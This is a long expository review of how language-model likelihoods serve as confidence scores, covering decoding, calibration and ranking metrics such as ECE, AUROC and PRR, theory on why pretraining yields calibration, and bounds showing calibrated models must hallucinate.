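# Language-model likelihoods as a measure of confidence, and the biases that distort them

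## What a likelihood is and how a confidence measure is tested

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use those probabilities to write. Given a question, the model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, the program picks one, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the probability that the model gave to an answer the answer's likelihood. Many systems use this likelihood as a measure of the model's confidence that the answer is right. A hospital's software might send a diagnosis to a doctor when the likelihood falls below a threshold. A search assistant might look up a fact when the likelihood is low and answer without searching when it is high.

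Treating likelihood as confidence is convenient because it takes almost no computation beyond what produced the answer. It is also open to doubt, because models learn to predict text, and probable text need not be true. Whether likelihood works as confidence depends on which likelihood one uses, how the model was trained, and what one expects of a confidence measure.

### Four scores from one model

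A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). At each step, the network processes all the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end.

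A system can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Many systems adjust the probabilities before they draw. One adjustment divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, and values below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.78. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The same output then has two probabilities, one before the adjustment and one after. In *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) accept the unadjusted one because, they argue, cutting off the unlikely tokens doesn't change the order of candidate outputs. This is only approximately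 true, because the share of probability removed varies from step to step.

The most direct score for a whole output is its sequence probability. Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for an output of *n* tokens. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of hundreds of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The product shrinks quickly even when every token is likely. For example, twenty tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.12.

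Length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \right)^{1/n}.$$

The twenty tokens now score 0.9, as would two hundred of the same kind. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), which tests models on healthcare exam questions, computes this geometric mean for each answer option and chooses the option with the highest. Papers also report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised likelihood. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among ten equally probable tokens.

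Averaging over tokens can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose an answer has nineteen routine tokens with probability 0.99 and one token, the name that answers the question, with probability 0.10. The geometric mean is still 0.88.

Where a single token states the decision, such as "B" in a multiple-choice test or "Yes" in a safety check, one can read the probability of that token alone. This is the answer-token probability,

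$$C = P(y_d \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{d-1}),$$

where *y<sub>d</sub>* is the deciding token. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, rewrite questions with longer answers as lettered choices so that such a token always exists. The condition in the formula matters a good deal for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In that case *C* is the probability of "B" after several paragraphs that may already have argued for B, which is a different quantity from the probability of B given the question.

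The remaining score divides an option's probability by the total over all permitted options. For a set 𝒴 of options,

$$\hat{C}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x)}.$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 to the letters A to D, and the remaining 0.30 to other text, then A scores 0.40 divided by 0.70, or 0.57. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) applies the same division to free-form answers. It asks the model whether the answer it just gave is correct, then divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". It retrieves only the twenty most probable tokens and counts an option outside those twenty as zero. In the paper's tests, the divided score separated right from wrong answers better than the raw one on every model and task. However, the divided score doesn't show how much probability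 the options had in total. If the four letters had probabilities of 0.004, 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.0005, A would still score 0.57, although the model would almost certainly have written something else.

### Probability of text and probability of truth

All four scores concern which text is likely to come next, but the confidence a doctor or an engineer needs is about whether the answer is true. The two can differ greatly, as a small example shows.

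A model asked for the capital of France might assign a probability of 0.50 to "Paris", 0.30 to "It's Paris", 0.15 to "The capital is Paris" and 0.05 to other text. The first three strings give the same answer, so that answer has a total probability of 0.95. Someone who measured confidence by the most probable string alone would get 0.50 and wrongly conclude that the model was unsure.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing for a patient. A model may assign them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The top phrase changes and the top score drops from 0.45 to 0.40, while the total for urgent care stays at 0.60. Researchers call such a total semantic confidence and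 estimate it by sampling many answers and grouping those that agree in meaning. Whether it is calibrated is a separate question, as is the bias that comes from competition between wordings.

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings does not show whether an answer is true. If a model were asked for the capital of Australia and put a total of 0.95 on various ways of saying Sydney, the total would be as high as it was for Paris, but the answer would be wrong. Aboulalaâ traces this to the training criterion, which scores a model by the probability it gives to the text in its training corpus and contains no term for whether that text is correct. The model learns to match how often each token comes next, and Aboulalaâ argues that doing this well entails nothing about whether an assertion is true.

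The probability that an answer comes next in the text is logically distinct from the probability that it is correct, but the two can be close in practice. If the training text contains many exam questions followed by correct answer keys, the next token after "Answer:" is usually the right letter. The two probabilities differ when the text is wrong, when it doesn't cover the question, or when the answer takes several words and can be phrased in many ways. Lin and colleagues illustrate the last case. Asked what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969, a model may reply with a full sentence that repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin. Neither detail has much bearing on whether the reply answers the question, but their tokens count as much toward the sequence probability as the tokens for the Moon landing. Awkward phrasing also lowers the score of a correct answer.

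Papers in this area often speak of uncertainty instead of confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats confidence as a property of one particular answer and uncertainty as a property of the model's whole distribution over possible answers. Other papers use "uncertainty" more loosely, to mean a confidence score with its sign reversed.

### Calibration and discrimination

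A confidence score can be good in two ways, and much confusion in the literature comes from running them together. Calibration is agreement between the score and the frequency of being right. Of the answers that score 0.8, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, for a score *s*,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

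Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the score's numerical values. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction between absolute and relative confidence scores.

Neither calibration nor good ranking implies the other. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer of a model that is right 60% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. Conversely, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, with a score of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.89 on every wrong one. That score ranks the answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because all the answers scored 0.89 are wrong when 89% of them should be right.

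Which property matters depends on how the scores are used. A system that sends its least confident tenth of answers to a human needs only the ranking, while one that weighs the chance of an error against the harm it would cause needs accurate probabilities. An engineer can often repair poor calibration afterwards by using a few hundred questions with known answers to learn a curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy. If the curve always rises, this doesn't change discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order.

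### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a bin with three answers looks the same as a bin with three thousand. For this reason, Yaldiz and colleagues plot a histogram of the confidence values beside it. They treat a model whose scores all cluster in one narrow range as uncalibrated for practical purposes, whatever the diagram looks like.

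Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into a number. With *N* answers in *M* bins,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

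ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. Suppose 50 answers score 0.72 and 90% of them are right, while another 50 score 0.78 and 60% are right. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.75 raises the ECE to 0.18, even though the model hasn't changed. There is no agreed way to draw the bins. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, uses fifteen bins of equal width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that ECE falls as the test set grows, even for a model whose calibration stays fixed. An ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in another may therefore tell us very little about which model is better calibrated.

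A more serious fault of ECE is that a useless confidence score can have a perfect ECE. *JUCAL* notes that replacing the confidence of every answer with the model's average accuracy reduces ECE to zero but removes all information about individual answers. A very high ECE is still a clear sign that something is wrong with the confidence scores, but a low ECE is much weaker evidence that they are useful.

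### Measuring discrimination

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure of ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Let *R* be the set of right answers and *W* the set of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\} \right).$$

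The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. By convention, a tie counts as half a win; *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on systems of several cooperating models, states this explicitly. A constant score therefore gets exactly 0.5, the same as random guessing. A perfect ranking gets 1.

A middling AUROC is easy to overrate, because using such a score to filter out errors can also remove many correct answers. Yona and colleagues find that published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers means also withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95 upwards. These figures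 come from one simulated distribution of scores, and a different distribution with the same AUROC would give somewhat different losses.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged, and it does not measure calibration. It is also affected by mistakes in marking which answers are right. Free-form answers are often marked by a program that counts the words they share with a reference answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how marking errors affect AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, AUROC becomes noisier and at worst drifts towards 0.5, but no method gains an unfair advantage. If the errors and the score both depend on a shared factor, such as answer length, AUROC is systematically off and can favour the wrong method.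 Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven ways of marking, and the ranking of the methods changed with the marking. Marking by another language model agreed with human judgments of 450 answers better than most of the word-counting rules did.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from a use instead of a pair of answers. Discard the least confident output, then the next least confident, and so on, and plot the average quality of what remains against the share discarded. The area under that curve is AUC<sub>score</sub>. Compare it with the area for discarding at random and the area for an oracle that always discards the worst output first:

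$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

If a model is right 70% of the time, discarding answers at random leaves its accuracy at 70% throughout, which gives an area of 0.70. The oracle reaches 100% accuracy once it has discarded the wrong 30%, and its area is about 0.95. A score with an area of 0.80 has a PRR of 0.40, meaning it achieves 40% of the oracle's improvement over random discarding. A score worse than random has a negative PRR.

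PRR can use graded measures of quality, so it suits translation and summarisation, where outputs are usually better or worse rather than right or wrong. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) prefer it for this reason in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. Like AUROC, PRR is unaffected by the scale of the confidence score and depends on how quality is measured. It also averages over all rejection rates, including rates so high that nearly all outputs are rejected and no one would use the system.

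### How ECE falls when only accuracy improves

ECE can fall simply because a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence values don't change. This is another weakness of ECE, and it matters for almost any comparison between models. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at confidence 0.99, and 70 are right. They fall in one bin, and the ECE is 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. If a better version of the model gets 85 right, with every answer still at 0.99, the ECE falls to 0.14.

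| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.99 on every answer | 70% | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Better model | 0.99 on every answer | 85% | 0.14 | 0.5 |

Calibration error, by the standard measure, has halved, even though the confidence score was 0.99 for every answer both times. Right and wrong answers still get the same score, so the score can't tell them apart and the AUROC stays at 0.5. The lower error does help a user who takes 0.99 at face value, who will now go wrong less often, but it comes from more accurate answers rather than a better confidence score.

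Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that, as a general rule, ECE equals |*a* − *q*| when confidence *q* is constant and accuracy is *a*. While a model is overconfident, each gain in accuracy therefore lowers its ECE by the same amount. A common alternative, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and in the example it also falls, from 0.29 to 0.15, because accuracy rises. Across 40 dataset-level comparisons between pairs of models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

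The pattern also appears in single models. Yaldiz and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards for correct answers. On a test of common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and its ECE fell by nearly as much, from 0.299 to 0.244. Most of its confidence values were close to 1 both before and after training, and the researchers attributed the lower ECE largely to the extra correct answers.

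One remedy is to compare two models only on the questions that both got right or both got wrong, so that their accuracy is equal. Yang and colleagues kept a median of 78% of the questions this way, and many apparent advantages in calibration shrank or reversed. Because this method drops the questions that only one model got right, they also use a second one, which keeps every answer and reweights one model's right and wrong answers to match the other's accuracy.

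### Base models and further training

What a likelihood means also depends on which stage of training produced the model. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model can continue a passage fluently, but it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Chatbots are post-trained models, which have gone through one or more further stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models, lists these stages in a common order: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning.

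Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with target answers, raising the probability of those answers. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), it uses the same likelihood loss as pretraining, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

Preference training uses judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgments, and its scores then guide the language model's training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without this second model.

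In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks, and training makes the successful outputs more probable. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution.

Pretraining and SFT fit probabilities to a body of text, while preference training and RLVR move them towards whatever earns approval or reward. So likelihoods from a base model and a chatbot can mean different things, even though the same formula produces them.

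Three biases recur in research on likelihood as a measure of confidence. The first is toward short outputs, because each additional token multiplies the sequence probability by a number no greater than 1. The second is toward common words and popular answers, which score higher than rare ones whether or not they are correct. The third comes from further training, which can raise confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

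## Theory: when training on text should give calibrated probabilities

Pretraining only adjusts a model to make the next token of real text more probable, and it involves no confidence score. Theorists have nonetheless found a reason to expect calibrated answers as a by-product, and the same reasoning helps identify where to expect calibration to fail. The argument starts from the formula used to score each prediction.

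### Log loss and honest probabilities

That formula is the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

Suppose a certain kind of passage continues with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" the other 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of *v* has an average loss of

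$$L(v) = -0.7 \ln v - 0.3 \ln (1 - v).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *v* equals the true frequency of 0.7. Hedging at *v* = 0.5 raises it only to 0.69, while overconfidence raises it to 0.76 at *v* = 0.9 and 1.39 at *v* = 0.99.

Statisticians call a loss proper if its average is lowest at the true probability. Log loss and the squared error behind the Brier score are both proper, but absolute error is not. If an event happens 70% of the time and a model gives it probability *v*, the average absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4*v*. This is lowest at *v* = 1, so training on absolute error would push the model to full certainty that the event will happen.

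The log loss of an answer is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, so training a model to predict each token also trains it to predict whole answers.

### Why low loss is not enough

Minimising a proper loss does not in general produce calibrated predictions, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. The true probabilities have the lowest loss, but training searches only among the predictors that one kind of model can express, and the best of those may be badly calibrated. Many people believe that minimising a proper loss is enough, and Błasiok and colleagues find this belief even in the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library.

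Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which turns a number *x* into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are negative, with *x* spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with *x* spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the two groups overlap. It is 0 for smaller *x* and 1 for larger *x*. An S-shaped curve can't match these sudden changes. The curve with the lowest log loss rises across the overlap and reaches about 0.8 at *x* = 1, although only half of the cases just below that point are positive. A constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher, so training moves away from it.

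There is an easy repair. Replace every output between about 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.5, round the rest to 0 or 1, and the loss falls. Logistic regression cannot carry out this relabelling itself. Błasiok and colleagues prove that miscalibration always comes with a repair of this kind. Write *f*(*x*) for the prediction, *y* for the outcome, ℓ for the loss and κ for any function that replaces one probability with another. If only the true probability minimises the average loss, as with log loss, then a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when

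$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa.$$

If a predictor is calibrated, the event happens in 70% of the cases it scores 0.7. Because the loss is proper, replacing 0.7 with any other number for all of those cases would not lower the average loss. If the predictor is miscalibrated, at least one score differs from the event's actual frequency. For example, if the event happens in 60% of the cases scored 0.7, changing that score to 0.6 lowers the average log loss on those cases from 0.696 to 0.673.

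This condition, called local loss optimality, compares a model only with relabelled versions of itself. Satisfying it is much easier than achieving the lowest possible loss, and a model can do so even if its predictions carry little information. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning satisfies the condition.

No real network satisfies it exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only gradual relabellings, without sudden jumps, and measures how much the best of them would reduce the loss. For squared loss,

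$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{possible reduction} \le 2\,\text{smCE},$$

where smCE, the smooth calibration error, is a relative of ECE that needs no bins. The square makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. A model whose loss could fall by only 0.01 may still have a calibration error of 0.1.

There is an informal argument that large neural networks come close to the condition. A deep network can carry out a simple relabelling with a few extra layers. If that would noticeably reduce the loss, training would probably have found it already, or the engineers would have added the layers. The argument depends on low loss on new data, and low loss on the training examples may not be enough. Earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and were often badly calibrated. Language models are trained on enormous corpora, in many cases with each text used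 once, so their losses on training data and new data stay close.

### From wordings to answers

A language model has no single output that represents the probability of "Paris, however phrased". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the theory to this case. They start with a collapsing function *B*, which assigns every possible reply to an answer class, so that all the wordings of "Paris" go to one class. The probability of class *k* is the total over its wordings,

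$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z) = k} P(z \mid x).$$

The most probable class counts as the model's answer. Calibration here means that the class's total probability, called the semantic confidence, matches how often that answer is right.

The first part of their argument has a complete proof. It considers one family of adjustments: for each level of confidence, choose a number τ between −1 and 1, multiply the probability of every reply in the top class by *e*<sup>τ</sup>, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Multiplying the top class by 0.64 brings its confidence down to 0.60 and leaves the wordings within the class in the same proportions. The theorem states that a model is calibrated on its top answers exactly when no adjustment in this family lowers its log loss. The slope of the loss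 shows why. For questions at confidence *c*,

$$\left. \frac{dL}{d\tau} \right|_{\tau = 0} = c - \text{accuracy}.$$

When confidence exceeds accuracy, the slope is positive, so lowering τ reduces the loss. When accuracy exceeds confidence, raising τ reduces the loss. The slope is zero only when confidence equals accuracy.

We can't conclude anything about an actual model from the theorem alone. We also need a reason to think that pretraining uses every such adjustment, and the argument for this has two steps, both only partially proved.

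The argument assumes that no adjustment a base model could easily learn would lower its loss by much. In support, Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and others, which covers networks slightly larger than those needed to represent the adjustments. The theorem supposes that training finds the lowest loss available to such networks, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model. The assumption must also hold separately for each kind of question, since an adjustment could barely lower the loss over the whole corpus but lower it substantially on trivia questions.

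The remaining question is which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes from left to right, so it can make Paris answers less likely only by changing the probability of the first token, then the second, and so on. To do this correctly, it must estimate at each point how likely the reply so far is to become a Paris answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and these running estimates. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training would find it.

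The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on a kind of question if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't predict the correct answer. This should be easy for a question like the capital of France. For a long calculation, a model that writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought) usually can't predict its final answer before doing the working, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration there. The theory also gives no reason to expect it from models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which replace log loss with other objectives, though these models could still be calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss, so the argument still applies to it.

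### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations. They used Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), in base versions and in "instruct" versions post-trained to follow instructions. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school-level word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models).

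The researchers included five examples in each prompt, all in one style: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, written-out reasoning. They took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, drew 50 replies to each at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted, and grouped the replies by answer. Simple text matching was enough for short mathematical answers, but they used another language model to match full sentences and pairs such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". They defined semantic confidence as the share of replies in the largest group and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

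| Model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Written-out reasoning (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

With few exceptions, only the base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, on mathematics as well as trivia. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Expected calibration error can fall merely because a model gets more answers right, but high accuracy can't explain these results. Among these base models, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and even the weak models had low error.

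The base model Mistral-7B was well calibrated, and a version with only supervised fine-tuning remained fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated. This is what we would expect if models lose calibration when they are trained on an objective other than log loss, though all three models come from one family. Nakkiran and colleagues blamed reinforcement learning in the earlier abstract of their paper, but in the ICLR 2026 version they write that "instruction-tuning procedures" in general break calibration. The new wording fits the DPO result better, but it is too broad because it also includes supervised fine-tuning.

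The failure with written-out reasoning is milder. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 scatter over various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays around 0.6. This is roughly what happened on GSM8K. A user who read 0.6 as the chance of being correct would distrust answers that were almost always right.

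The pattern in the table fits the theory, but it could have other causes, since earlier studies had already reported that preference training and written-out reasoning can harm calibration. The researchers therefore ran a more specific test of whether the calibrated models are the ones that can predict their own answers. They added small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained each adapter to produce its model's eventual answer directly from the question. They tested each model on GSM8K in three answer styles, for 15 cases in total. Calibration error was low when the adapter closely matched the model's real distribution of answers. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high when models wrote out their reasoning, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results fit the theory, but there were few cases and most of the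 poorly calibrated ones used written-out reasoning, so something else about that style could also explain them.

### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Calibration doesn't keep a model from being wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with birthdays. Suppose nothing in a model's training data indicates when a certain person was born. The calibrated choice is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%, because 0.27% of dates rated that way will be correct. But any date the model writes then has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. When the researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

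Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a general result of this kind. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, which no rule would let anyone work out. Their proof combines three observations:

1. Any training set misses some facts. A classic estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the probability that the next fact will be a new one at about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many others have probably not turned up yet.
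2. A calibrated model produces statements about as often as they occur in real text, so it must give the unseen statements roughly that much probability in total.
3. Among unseen statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data give no way to tell them apart. Nearly all of this probability therefore falls on falsehoods.

The result is a lower bound:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}.$$

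They also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so no one can raise the bound by much. The bound does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules. Most real book titles appear many times in a large corpus, so the bound does not explain why chatbots invent references, and these inventions must have other causes.

Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that are given questions and may answer "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound approaches 20% as the training set becomes very large. Assuming perfect calibration, their formula gives a minimum error rate of 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

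They use the slope argument again to explain why base models should be calibrated. If the model gives the outputs it rates above a certain threshold more or less total probability than they have in the training text, multiplying their probabilities by some common factor other than 1 will lower the log loss. Training should therefore remove most of the difference. This kind of calibration has to hold at only one threshold, so it is a weaker condition than low ECE.

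Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 entries about films. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies and repeated a small share of the training examples, sometimes only 5%. The repetition made the models less calibrated but reduced hallucinations by up to 40%, and the reduction was clear in six of eight set-ups.

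Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show under nearly the same assumptions that the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data makes falsehoods unavoidable. A badly calibrated model will therefore still hallucinate if it often produces new statements. Repetition presumably reduces hallucination by moving probability back to statements the model has seen.

The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' lunches but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some new ones more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and find that some of the probability on unseen statements then goes to true discoveries. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training sets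 with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct new predictions.

A model need not give up accurate confidence to stop making things up. In these theorems, "calibrated" means that a model produces statements about as often as they occur in text. For a confidence score, it means that answers are right as often as the score indicates. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), which studies the calibration of confidence scores, warns that its results can't be equated with those of Kalai and Vempala because the definitions differ. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" about obscure birthdays is miscalibrated in the first sense, because such replies are rare in its training text, but its confidence scores on the answers it does give could still be accurate. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that has a database of answers and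 a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

### From sampled answers to a single likelihood

The birthday example also shows that the likelihood scores many systems use can be far from the probabilities the theory describes. If someone samples 50 replies about an unknown birthday, they will scatter over nearly 50 dates. The most common date will usually appear twice, so the semantic confidence will be only 0.04. A single reply may still have a high likelihood score. Suppose the reply is a full sentence with nine routine tokens at 0.99 each, plus a day token and a month token with a joint probability of 1/365. Its length-normalised likelihood is 0.58, although the date is almost certainly wrong.

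The sequence probability can also understate confidence, because it covers only one wording of an answer, while the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues is about the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. In multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, each class contains a single string, so the answer-token probability is the semantic confidence. If a base model answers such questions directly, the theory applies to this probability, which can be read off without sampling.

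Even semantic confidence can mislead when a question has several correct answers. Asked to name a Nordic capital, a model might give Copenhagen, Helsinki, Oslo, Reykjavik and Stockholm a probability of 0.2 each, so its confidence in any one of them is low even though all five are right. The model can still be calibrated in the theory's sense, because there an answer counts as correct when it matches the one that follows in the text. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that as the number of correct answers grew, models became more accurate but less confident, and that confidence fell more steeply in larger models.

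The theory also applies only when the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, because a model that matches what people write can repeat their mistakes.

The theory does not predict whether most chatbots' probabilities will match how often they are right, because these models have also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning, which the argument does not cover.

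## Reliability tests on questions with known answers

The most direct way to check whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy is to give it questions with known answers. Researchers record the probability the model gives to each answer it chooses, then compare those probabilities with how often the answers are right. Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, because the model can answer with a single letter, which a program can mark.

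### Base models and lettered options

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know* (2020) found that the probabilities the T5 model gave to candidate answers were often far from its accuracy, even though T5 beat GPT-3 on some of the datasets. Phrasing each candidate answer in several ways and adding relevant passages to the question improved calibration.

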